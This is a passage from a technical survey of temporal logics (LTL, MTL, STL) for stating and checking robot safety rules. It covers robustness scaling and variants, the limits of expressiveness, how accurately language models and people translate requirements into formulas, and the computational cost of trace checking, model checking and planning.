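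Fainekos and Pappas show that sampled data can still support a conclusion about continuous time if the signals cannot change too much between samples. At 20 samples a second, every moment is within 25 ms of a sample. If the arm speeds up no faster than it brakes, its speed changes by at most 0.083 m/s in that time. With the arm moving at 1.0 m/s and the worker walking at 1.6 m/s, the distance between them changes by at most 0.065 m. A sampled robustness above 0.083 therefore shows that the rule also held between samples.

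### Metres and metres per second

The step values in the table have different units. The values 0.41 and 0.11 are in metres, while −0.05 and 0.05 are in metres per second, but the minimum compares them as if they had the same unit. If an engineer records speed in millimetres per second and leaves distance in metres, the speed margin at the third sample becomes −50. The larger margin at that sample is then the distance margin, −0.19, which is also the smallest step value. The result for the same run therefore changes from 0.05 m/s too fast to 0.19 m too close.

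Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example has the same form as the robot's rule: if a car's engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute, its speed must be above 20. Engine margins run into the thousands and speed margins into the tens, so one can hide the other completely. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour instead of per minute makes the problem worse. They note that most industrial specifications pair a trigger with a countermeasure in this way.

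The usual remedy is to normalise each margin by dividing it by a typical size for its quantity. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows why this helps. A car must either stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute within thirty seconds. It never goes faster than 5, so its speed margin is 45. That is close to the largest possible speed margin, 50, but it looks like a near miss on a scale of thousands.

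*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) suggests using known operating bounds for the scaling. Somebody still has to choose the bounds, and the choice affects the result. The table repeats the four-sample calculation with different scales.

| Scale | Robustness | Quantity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Metres and metres per second | −0.05 | Speed |
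| Metres and millimetres per second | −0.19 | Distance |
| Fractions of a 2 m sensor range and a 1 m/s top speed | −0.05 | Speed |
| Fractions of the limits, 1.09 m and 0.25 m/s | −0.17 | Distance |

The choice of scale does not change the sign of the robustness, so it does not affect the verdict. However, normalised robustness has no physical unit and cannot be compared directly between robots that use different ranges. The error guarantee still holds if the engineer converts it back to physical units. With the ranges in the third row, a robustness of 0.05 allows for errors of up to 0.1 m in distance and 0.05 m/s in speed.

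When physics connects the two quantities, a better remedy is to combine them in one basic statement. The separation formula converts speed into a required distance, so its margin is always in metres. The margins for the four samples are 0.41, 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22 m, so the run that broke the simple rule satisfies the separation formula with 0.22 m to spare. The simple rule requires 1.09 m whenever an arm moves faster than 0.25 m/s, but at 0.30 m/s about 0.55 m is enough.

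### One bad step or four

Suppose a second arm stays 0.90 m from the worker and moves at 0.30 m/s at all four samples. Every step value is −0.05, so the robustness is also −0.05. The first arm broke the rule at one sample and the second at all four, but they have the same score because the minimum depends only on the worst step.

Satisfied rules have the same problem. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) compares two robots that must stay at least 1 m from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 m away the whole time, and the other stays 5 m away except for one moment at 1.01 m. Both have a robustness of 0.01.

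A plain average of the step values is unsafe because it can be positive even when an arm breaks the rule. Scaled by the sensor range and the top speed, the first arm's step values are 0.205, 0.055, −0.05 and 0.05. The arm broke the rule, but the average is 0.065.

The arithmetic-geometric mean robustness that Ahmad uses avoids this mistake. For "always", if any step value is negative, it adds up only the negative values and divides by the total number of steps. If all are positive, it adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. Its sign always agrees with that of the ordinary robustness. It gives −0.0125 for the first arm and −0.05 for the second when applied to the scaled step values, so it distinguishes one bad step from four.

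With averaging, the size of the score no longer guarantees how much error the arm can tolerate before it breaks the rule. If the first arm's third speed had been 0.24 m/s, the arm would have obeyed the rule with an ordinary robustness of 0.01. The averaged score would be about 0.078, but an error of only 0.02 m/s would break the rule. Averaging also makes violations look smaller. If the original bad step occurs in a log of 400 samples, the score is −0.000125, which an engineer could easily mistake for a rounding error.

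*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) examines another variant, which combines two positive margins x and y as 1/(1/x + 1/y). Both margins always affect the result. For example, two margins of 0.2 give 0.1, while margins of 0.2 and 1.0 give 0.17. The paper gives examples of traces that this variant ranks more sensibly than the minimum does, but finds that it is not always better.

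Smooth variants are meant for software that improves a robot's motion in small steps, which works better if the score changes gradually. The sample that determines a minimum can change abruptly. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the minimum with a weighted average in which each value x has the weight e^(−30x), so the lowest values dominate. For the unscaled step values this gives −0.044, close to the true minimum of −0.05.

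However, the smooth approximation can get the sign wrong when the robustness is near zero. If the third speed had been 0.26 m/s, the arm would still have broken the rule, with a robustness of −0.01, but the smooth approximation would have given about +0.001. A controller can use it to choose a motion, as long as the final check uses the exact minimum.

### Margin and injury

Ahmad calls the size of a negative robustness the severity of the violation. The term is reasonable for how far a trace is from satisfying a formula, but robustness is a poor measure of how badly somebody might be hurt. At the third sample the arm was 0.90 m from the worker, so the violation of 0.05 m/s injured nobody. At contact, the same excess would increase the force of the blow by an amount that depends on the body part. By the collision formula in ISO/TS 15066, it would add about 24 N to a blow to the chest from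 the 24 kg arm that Svarny and colleagues used, and about 10 N to a blow to the hand.

A larger violation can be less harmful than a smaller one. An arm that backs away from a worker at 0.75 m/s breaks the speed rule by 0.5 m/s, ten times as much as an arm that moves towards the worker's face at 0.30 m/s. The limits also mark the onset of pain rather than injury. To measure severity, an engineer would need a model that estimates the likely injury from force, contact area, body part and duration. An STL formula could then use the model's output as a signal.

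### The eight hazards in STL

The table gives an STL formula for each of the mobile arm's hazards. The new signals are the screwdriver's speed ω, the distance p from the robot to the paint store (negative inside the store), the total time e that the worker has spent guiding the arm, and the load's acceleration a. As in the overview *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, the trace may also contain true-or-false signals, and ↑ marks the moment when one becomes true.

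| Hazard | Formula | What the trace must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | G(handover → ω ≤ 1 rpm) | The tool's actual speed |
| Forbidden place | G(p ≥ 0) | The position along the whole route |
| Excess force | G(f ≤ 280) ∧ G ¬((f ≥ 1) U[0.5 s, ∞) (f > 140)) | Force readings, and the part of the body touched |
| Excess speed near a person | G(d < 1.5 → v ≤ 0.25) | Distance and speed |
| Too small a distance | G(approaching → d ≥ 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²) | Distance, speed, and when the force limit takes over |
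| Missed deadline | G(↑grasp → F[0 s, 2 s] open) | The moments of grasp and release |
| Accumulated exposure | G(e ≤ 30 min) | A running total calculated outside the formula |
| Spill or tipping | G((open_tin ∧ ¬emergency_stop) → a ≤ 1.5) | The load's acceleration |

The first formula improves on the LTL version by referring to the screwdriver's actual speed instead of the command to switch it off. It therefore also covers a tool that is still slowing down or that somebody has switched on again.

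The force rule has the same form as in MTL and counts any force of at least 1 N as contact. Its verdicts are right, but its robustness can be a misleading measure of the margin. A blow of 200 N that lasts 0.3 s is within the limits, and one would expect a margin of 80 N. The robustness is only 1 N, because an error of 1 N in the force signal before the blow would make the blow look like part of a longer contact. The engineer should therefore calculate the robustness of each half of the rule separately.

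Because "open" is either true or false, robustness shows only whether the gripper met the deadline. A gripper that opens after 0.5 s scores the same as one that opens after 1.9 s. Donzé and Maler addressed this weakness by defining a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. If only the opening can be late, the two grippers have time margins of 1.5 s and 0.1 s.

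### What STL cannot state

Like MTL, STL cannot total separate periods, so the accumulated exposure in the table has to be added up outside the formula. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in a power-grid standard, which allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for a total of at most 1.6 ms in any minute. The paper adds an operator for sampled traces that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time. With this operator, the exposure rule can be written as a requirement that the worker spend a total of at least seven and a half hours of an eight-hour shift not guiding the arm.

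Chen and colleagues argue that no formula of plain STL can express such a total. That claim is too strong for a short sampled trace, since a formula could list every permitted combination of samples. But the list would be far too long to write for 30 minutes spread over a shift.

STL also cannot compare a signal with its own earlier value. It can require the arm to come to rest near a fixed position after a worker bumps into it, but not near wherever it was before the bump. Donzé and Maler explain that STL can combine values from different times only after comparisons have turned them into true or false. For the same reason, STL cannot derive acceleration from speed, so the spill rule needs acceleration as a separate signal.

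More expressive logics remove this restriction. STL*, for which Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024) developed faster checking methods, can store a value and use it later. Signal first-order logic, which Chalupa and colleagues study, goes further and can refer to "some value" without fixing it in advance. In one of their examples, a signal must stay within 0.5 of some constant level for 8 time units, starting at most 10 units after a trigger. In the allowed 8-unit window where the signal varies least, its highest and lowest values differ by 1.25. The best constant level is halfway between them, 0.625 from each, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

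A safety target may also be a probability, such as "the chance that a handover exceeds 280 N is below one in 10,000". An STL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, so it can only express whether a single handover exceeds 280 N. Donzé and Maler note that the probability belongs to a set of behaviours. A stochastic extension of STL can state the target by bounding the probability that a trace satisfies G(f ≤ 280). Checking this bound requires either a trustworthy model of how handovers vary or a large number of tests. If the trials are independent and representative, an engineer would need about 30,000 handovers without a violation to be 95% confident that the target is met.

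Other requirements compare executions. Suppose that rewording an instruction must not change the peak force of a handover by more than 10 N. A run that peaks at 60 N is acceptable on its own, and so is one that peaks at 90 N, so both would have to satisfy any STL formula for this requirement. The formula would then allow the two runs together, although their peaks differ by 30 N. Such requirements are called hyperproperties, and expressing them requires a logic such as HyperSTL, whose formulas can refer to every pair of traces. An engineer with two recordings can instead combine them into one trace with two force signals and use ordinary STL, but this checks only recorded pairs.

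None of these extensions helps with a quantity that the trace doesn't record. The same-word test also applies to signals. If a safe and an unsafe execution produce identical signals, every STL formula gives them the same verdict and the same robustness. Suppose the arm presses on a worker's hand with a steady 100 N, once with a flat pad of 4 cm² and once with a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm². The pressure is 25 N/cm² with the pad and 1,000 N/cm² with the tip. If the trace records only force, both executions satisfy the 140 N limit with the same margin of 40 N.

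## Getting the formula right: translation by models and reading by people

A rule can fail to protect people when its formula differs from what the rule-writer meant, even if the trace records every relevant quantity. People usually state safety rules in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into formulas, and a more expressive logic allows more translation mistakes.

An LTL translation can have the wrong operators or the wrong symbols. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) scored operators and symbols separately. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, got the operators right for every sentence in three test settings, but it got the symbols right in only 39% to 74% of cases. It did worst in a warehouse, where people's words for items often differed from the system's names. An STL translation can also have the wrong signal, unit, threshold or time interval.

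### One sentence and four wrong formulas

Suppose the workshop gives the mobile arm this rule: "Stay half a metre away and let go within two seconds of contact." Before writing any formula, the rule-writer has to decide what the half metre separates. If it were the gripper and the worker, the arm could never deliver the part. So let d be the distance in metres from the arm's wheeled base to the worker. Let "contact" be true while the worker's hand is on the part, and "open" while the gripper is fully open. The rule is then

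G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ G(↑contact → F[0 s, 2 s] open)

Each formula in the table is a plausible mistranslation.

| Error | Formula | Physical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ (↑contact → F[0 s, 2 s] open) | The release rule applies only at the first moment of the run, when nobody is touching the part. After that, the gripper may hold on indefinitely. |
| Unit | The correct formula, but the robot records d in millimetres | The base may come within half a millimetre of the worker. |
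| Signal | G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ G(↑gripper_touch → F[0 s, 2 s] open) | The gripper's own touch sensor starts the clock, so the arm has to drop the part within two seconds of picking it up. |
| Event | G ¬↑(d < 0.5) ∧ G(↑contact → F[0 s, 2 s] open) | The rule forbids only crossing the half-metre line. If the worker is already 0.3 m away when the run starts, the base may move closer still. |

All four formulas are grammatical STL. Three of them also accept an ordinary successful run, in which the base stays at least 0.7 m away and the gripper opens one second after contact, so a demonstration that went well would reveal only the signal error.

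### Language models that write STL

Ye and colleagues built STL-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of translation. It contains 28,880 pairs of a requirement and its STL formula, in English and Chinese, from six engineering fields including robotics. In 73% of the pairs, the translator has to calculate something before writing the formula, such as the number of seconds in half an hour.

The translator ReasonSTL leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. A language model with four billion parameters, small enough to run locally, identifies the calculations a requirement needs. It then calls one of four tools, which convert durations, convert units, evaluate arithmetic or find the difference between two times. The model assembles the formula from the results. During training, it was rewarded for correct intermediate steps, but only half as much if the final formula was wrong.

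The table gives results for the English requirements. The structure score ignores signals, thresholds and time limits, while the full score also requires those to match. The last column shows how people judged a sample of 100 translations by meaning.

| Model | Structure | Full formula | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 33% | 31% | 50% |
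| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 26% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 22% | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 17% | Not reported |
| The same small model before training | 11% | 7% | Not reported |

ReasonSTL's large lead almost disappears in the last column. The automatic score had penalised the large models for harmless differences, such as writing "rotational_speed" where the reference formula had "rpm". On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, ReasonSTL scored 54%, Claude Opus 4.7 53% and DeepSeek-V4 51%. The small model therefore suits a firm that wants to keep its requirements private, but nearly half of its formulas were wrong. Newer models may do better. Ye and colleagues recommend using ReasonSTL only to draft formulas for experts to review.

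The mistakes resemble those in the workshop example. GPT-5.4 often made the event error. For a rule about what must hold "if the current surges past 75 amperes", it wrote a formula that applied only at the moment the current crossed 75 amperes, while the reference formula applied whenever the current was above that level. Of the 75 wrong formulas that Ye and colleagues analysed, 30 had a mistake of this kind, 26 had a wrong number or unit, and 26 had a problem with a signal's name. Some had more than one of these mistakes.

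An antenna's pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds, and whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, it had to fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. ReasonSTL made a scope error by putting the second requirement outside the "always" operator, so that requirement applied only at the start.

STL-Bench's scoring is not strict enough for safety limits. The automatic comparison allows a fixed tolerance of 0.1 on thresholds and times, so 0.41 m would pass as a translation of half a metre. The reference formulas also contain errors. One requirement was that a robot keep its tool within 5 cm of a target, but the reference formula allowed only 5 mm in each direction.

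### Sentences with two meanings

Sometimes a sentence has no single correct translation. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The ban on A may apply only to the trip to C, or to both trips:

- F[0 s, 10 s] B ∨ (F[0 s, 10 s] C ∧ G[0 s, 10 s] ¬A)
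- F[0 s, 10 s] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0 s, 10 s] ¬A

The first formula allows the robot to drive through A on its way to B. The difference matters a great deal if somebody is working in A.

Their software keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of a sentence instead of only the best one. It turns each analysis into a formula using fixed templates, merges equivalent formulas, and scores the ones that remain. They tried it on 12 sentences. Seven had one meaning each, and the other five had 14 meanings between them. The software found every meaning and added no spurious ones. ChatGPT, given the five ambiguous sentences, found 11 of the 14. In one mistake, its formula banned the robot from A only once it had reached C. Twelve sentences chosen to illustrate a method can't establish an accuracy rate, and the templates cover little beyond reaching and avoiding places.

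The scores should not determine which formula the robot uses. For the sentence above, the software gave 68% to the formula that lets the robot cross A. That score reflects how the parser ranks the possible analyses. It doesn't measure what the user wanted or whether someone might be standing in A. Every run that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, so a cautious rule-writer can choose the second. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user a path for each formula and letting them pick.

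The workshop's sentence is ambiguous too. "Within two seconds of contact" could apply to both halves, so that the arm must let go and back off to half a metre within that time:

G(↑contact → F[0 s, 2 s] (open ∧ d ≥ 0.5))

This formula sets no minimum distance before contact, so the base could drive into the worker on the way to the handover.

### Translators with a restricted choice

A program can avoid some mistakes by limiting what the translator can write. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025), one small model marks the words that refer to symbols, and a second writes the formula piece by piece. At each step, the software blocks every piece that the grammar of temporal logic does not allow, leaving at most 20 options out of a vocabulary of about 32,000.

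With 2,000 training examples, the translator correctly translated more than 99% of the instructions in each of three collections of robot instructions. When one collection was left out of the training data, accuracy on it fell to between 21% and 63%. The formulas were still grammatical, but a grammatical formula can be wrong, as the four wrong formulas for the mobile arm show.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich, 2026) restricts the choice further by treating translation into LTL as a set of multiple-choice questions. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the questions are whether there is a place to visit and which one, and whether there is a place to avoid and which one. A small classifier answers them all at once, and fixed templates turn the answers into a formula.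 For nested formulas that no list of questions covers, a second version builds the formula one level at a time.

| Test | Classifier | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered places and objects | 80.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Formula shapes absent from training | 66.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The two large models run in data centres. In the first and third tests, the classifier takes about a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. That suits an underground rover with no network connection, though even there it mistranslates about one command in 22.

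The rover also has deadlines, such as leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds of placing a charge. As in SafeManip, the clock runs outside the formula. Schön and colleagues supply symbols for deadlines of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, and the translator only has to pick one, so it cannot make a unit error. But if an operator asks for 45 seconds, no combination of answers produces the right formula.

The scores of 95% on the rover and about 50% on STL-Bench don't show that LTL is easier to translate than STL, because the tests differ in sentences, models, training and scoring. Even within LTL, SENTINEL found that models translated ordering rules far better than rules about dangerous states. A fair comparison would use the same requirements, the same model with the same amount of help, and the same list of signals. The LTL version would also need definitions for symbols such as closer_than_half_a_metre,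 and mistakes in those definitions should count against it, since the STL translator has to get the same numbers right. Both translations could then run on the same recorded traces, which experts would label safe or unsafe in advance.

### How well people read formulas

Reviewing a formula is harder than it looks. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults STL specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant judged 30 cases, deciding whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

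On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Everyone received a short introduction with practice questions, and the study did not compare kinds of training. People who already knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

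Participants tended to approve specifications, which is the most worrying result for robot safety. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A safety reviewer would make the same mistake by approving a formula because a gentle handover satisfies it. Siu and colleagues caution against applying their percentages directly to real robots, where the stakes and the reviewers' experience differ. But the participants' task was similar to a safety reviewer's, which is to decide whether any behaviour the formula allows could hurt somebody.

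LTL is difficult for people too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students in a later year | 47% | 24% |

People made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always", the same scope error that ReasonSTL made with the antenna. When reading, many people mistook the strong "until", which requires its second part to happen, for the weak one.

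Greenman and colleagues asked only about short formulas without numbers, over three lights or three parts of a train, so error rates for real STL rules could well be higher. Better teaching may help. *Tempus fugit (2026)*, a computer game, introduces complete beginners to reading temporal logic, but its designers have not yet studied how much players learn.

### Example traces, back-translation and boundary values

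Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by judging examples as well as formulas. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people who had to produce one trace that satisfies a formula and one that violates it might have made fewer mistakes. For the mobile arm, three traces catch all four wrong formulas:

- **A late release.** The base stays 1 m away, but the gripper opens five seconds after contact. The correct formula rejects this trace, and the formula with the scope error accepts it.
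- **A worker who is too close from the start.** The worker stands 0.3 m from the base throughout. The correct formula rejects this trace, while those with the unit and event errors accept it.
- **A good handover.** The arm carries the part for 15 seconds and releases it one second after contact. The correct formula accepts this trace, and the one with the signal error rejects it.

The second trace has to come from the robot's own log. If an engineer types in 0.3 by hand, the formula rejects it as it should, and nobody discovers that the robot would have recorded 300. The robustness value can also reveal this mistake. If the base comes no closer than 0.7 m, the margin on distance should be 0.2, so a margin of 699.5 means the units are wrong.

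Software can search for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree. It can also learn a whole formula from examples, or just a formula's thresholds from demonstrations. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries (2026)*, a teacher labels traces and answers questions in plain language, and the software works out the LTL formula. The method has not yet been tested with human teachers, who sometimes mislabel traces.

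Back-translation means translating a formula back into English and comparing it with the original rule. Schön and colleagues used a version of it to clean their training data. One call to Claude Opus 5.5 reworded a sentence, and a separate call, which saw only the new wording and a list of permitted symbols, translated it into LTL. They kept the new wording only if the resulting formula was equivalent to the original formula, which happened for 7,488 of 7,780 sentences.

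For a safety rule, the second model should likewise not see the original sentence, or it may repeat what the rule-writer meant instead of what the formula requires. It also needs the definition and unit of every signal. Without them, "d is always at least 0.5" sounds right whether d is in metres or millimetres. People in Siu and colleagues' study did no better with English text than with formulas, so a fluent back-translation may be easier to approve without being easier to check. Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a given one is. The four wrong formulas would make good alternatives for such a test.

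The engineer checks the numbers in a formula by testing values just inside, exactly on and just outside each limit. For the mobile arm, these are distances of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 m, and releases 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds after contact. The first two values in each set should pass and the third should fail. The distance tests would reveal the 0.41 m threshold that STL-Bench counts as correct. The timing tests would reveal a tool that counts samples instead of seconds. At 20 samples a second, the interval from 0 to 2 would last only a tenth of a second in such a tool, so a release after 1.9 seconds would fail.

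## What checking costs as the logic grows richer

Even when a formula matches what the rule-writer meant, software still has to check it, and the computation required depends on how many behaviours the check must cover. Trace checking determines whether a single record, such as the mobile arm's predicted record of one handover, satisfies the formula. Model checking determines whether every handover possible in a model of the arm would satisfy it. Synthesis computes a plan or controller that satisfies it. Trace checking takes little computation, even in STL. Model checking and synthesis are already hard in LTL, and for some richer logics no algorithm can do them in general.

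### Checking one trace

A program can check an LTL formula on a finite word by working backwards from the last step, recording which parts of the formula are true at each step. To evaluate "until", it looks only at the current step and the next one, because φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Checking a formula with 20 parts on a word of 100 steps therefore requires 2,000 truth values. RoboGuard and similar checkers build an automaton instead. The automaton can be much larger than the formula, but the checker can reuse it for every plan under the same rules.

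Time intervals add little to this computation. At 20 samples a second, the robustness of G[0 s, 30 s] φ at any moment is the smallest of 601 values. A program can avoid comparing all 601 again at every sample by working backwards through the samples and keeping a list of candidates for the minimum. When it reaches a new sample, it deletes every later candidate that is at least as large, because the new value will stay inside the 30-second window for longer. Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per sample doesn't grow with the length of the window.

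One minute of motion at 20 samples a second is 1,200 samples. Checking a rule set with 50 parts then requires computing about 60,000 values, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Checking a trace takes a lot of computation in STL*, the extension that can store values. The direct method repeats the rest of the check for each value that could be stored, so a formula that stores one value needs about 1,200², or 1.4 million, evaluations for each of its parts. A formula that stores two values, one nested inside the other, needs about 1.7 billion. Ghorbel and Prabhu describe the algorithms that preceded theirs as intractable.

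### Checking every behaviour

The table gives the worst-case computational complexity of each task. For LTL, the model is a finite machine. For MTL and MITL, it is a timed automaton, which is a finite machine with clocks. For STL, it is a hybrid automaton, in which quantities such as speed change continuously within each mode, and each mode has its own rules of motion. A braking arm has at least two modes, one for the reaction time and one for the braking.

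| Logic | Task | Time model | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Trace checking | Steps | Proportional to steps × formula parts |
| LTL | Model checking | Steps | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | Synthesis against an environment | Steps | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| MTL | Model checking | Whole ticks | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL | Model checking | Events at real-valued times, finite words | Decidable, but non-primitive recursive |
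| MTL | Model checking | Events at real-valued times, infinite words | Undecidable |
| MTL | Model checking | Continuous | Undecidable |
| MITL | Model checking | Real-valued times | EXPSPACE-complete |
| STL | Trace checking | Samples | Proportional to samples × formula parts |
| STL | Planning one trajectory | Samples | NP-hard |
| STL | Model checking of general hybrid automata | Continuous | Undecidable |

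PSPACE means the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially, and 2EXPTIME allows time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. Sistla and Clarke proved the PSPACE result for LTL in 1985, and Pnueli and Rosner proved the synthesis result in 1989.

These are worst cases, and LTL model checking is usually much faster. Its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the model, and safety rules tend to be short. Synthesis takes more computation because the synthesized software needs a response to everything the environment might do. For example, a worker may step forward, step back or stand still at every moment, and the software must handle every sequence of these choices.

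The last row follows from a result about reachability, the question of whether a system can reach a given state. In 1995 Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid automata in general, even quite simple ones. "The arm never reaches an unsafe state" is an STL formula, so an algorithm that could check every STL formula on every hybrid automaton would also decide reachability. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give this undecidability as the reason to look for a more restricted version of STL.

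### Why exact delays cause undecidability

In the MTL rows, exact delays make checking difficult because a formula that uses them can describe the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

At any moment, the machine's memory is a string of symbols. Any number of events can fit into one second, so a timed word can represent the whole string within that second, with one event per symbol. The next second holds the string after the machine's next move. Formulas such as

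G(p → F=1 q)

copy the string from one second to the next, since each p must have a q exactly one second after it. Other parts of the formula describe the few symbols that the machine changes. A timed word then satisfies the whole formula only if it records a computation that halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable.

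Several earlier papers had claimed that this argument rules out every version of MTL with exact delays. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, found that it fails under event-based semantics. The formula above guarantees that every p has a copy, but not that every q is one. Extra symbols can therefore appear in the string, and a formula can't detect them, because there may have been no event one second earlier at which to evaluate anything. In continuous time, a formula also covers moments without events, so it can detect them.

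A machine whose memory can acquire stray symbols is weaker than a Turing machine, and over finite words an algorithm can answer the questions about it. The computation required is still non-primitive recursive, which means it grows faster than 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ), or any taller tower of powers of fixed height. Adding operators that refer to the past makes the logic undecidable again, because a formula can then require every q to have a p exactly one second before it.

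Model checking is decidable for most robot safety rules. Ouaknine and Worrell prove that it is decidable, even over infinite words, for a part of MTL that includes "always" limits and responses with a deadline, such as the two-second limit for opening the gripper. However, an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish may still take far too long to be useful.

MITL has a single, lower entry in the table because it forbids exact delays. A nearly exact delay is still harder to check than a loose one. Yu, Lee and Bae (2026), in *Unfolding Continuous Time*, measure this by the resolution of an interval, which is its upper end divided by its width, rounded up.

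| Interval | Upper end ÷ width | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 s | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 |
| 60 to 90 s | 90 ÷ 30 | 3 |
| 29 to 31 s | 31 ÷ 2 | 16 |
| 29.9 to 30.1 s | 30.1 ÷ 0.2 | 151 |
| Exactly 30 s | 30 ÷ 0 | Undefined |

One construction turns an STL formula into a finite machine with clocks. The exponent in its bound on the number of states is proportional to the formula's length times its highest resolution. Checking a simple deadline therefore takes little computation, however long the deadline is. For a rule such as the glue clamp's 60 to 90 seconds, the rule-writer should choose the widest interval that is still safe.

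### Planning as mixed-integer optimisation

Planning a single trajectory is easier than synthesising a strategy, because the software treats the motion of everything else as known. One common method is mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver finds values for both ordinary numerical variables, such as positions and speeds, and variables that can only be 0 or 1. Raman, Donzé and colleagues applied this method to STL in 2014.

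Take the rule that the arm must be at least 1.09 m from a person or move at no more than 0.25 m/s. At each step, the solver gets these constraints:

- ρ ≤ d − 1.09 + M(1 − z₁)
- ρ ≤ 0.25 − v + M(1 − z₂)
- z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1
- ρ ≥ 0

M is a constant much larger than any margin, say 1,000. The first line requires the distance margin to be at least ρ if z₁ is 1, and allows almost any distance if z₁ is 0. The two yes-or-no variables record whether the arm obeys the rule by keeping its distance or by moving slowly, and the third line requires at least one of these. If the solver maximizes ρ, the result equals the trajectory's robustness, as *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) notes for an encoding of this kind.

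The 2014 encoding used roughly one yes-or-no variable for each node in the formula's tree. A later, smaller version uses one for each basic statement at each time step, so 20 statements over 100 steps need 2,000 variables. These have 2^2,000 possible settings, or about 10^602. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, conclude that the method can run in real time only for small systems.

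Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduce the number of binary variables. An "and" needs none, because all its parts must hold, leaving the solver no choice. An "or" with N options needs log₂(N + 1) variables, rounded up, which is enough to give each option a binary code and leave one for the case where the solver doesn't have to satisfy the "or". For "always a, and eventually b" over 100 steps, the older encoding needs 200 variables and theirs needs 7, since seven binary digits can number the 100 steps at which b might happen.

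The saving is smaller when a rule contains many separate choices. In one simulated task, a robot has to pass four rectangular obstacles and reach one of two rectangular goals. To stay outside an obstacle, the robot must be to its left, to its right, above it or below it at every step, and the choice can change from step to step. The older encoding needs a variable for each side of the six rectangles at each of 26 time points, which makes 624. The newer one needs three variables per obstacle at each time point, which makes 312, plus six for the choice of goal and arrival time.

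Kurtz and Lin timed both encodings on a laptop. The table shows solve times in seconds.

| Task | Older, 25 steps | Newer, 25 steps | Older, 50 steps | Newer, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 0.66 | 0.58 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Pass between obstacles | 2.3 | 5.9 | 169 | 158 |
| Visit one target from each of five groups | 3.4 | 16.8 | Over 7,500 | 2,666 |
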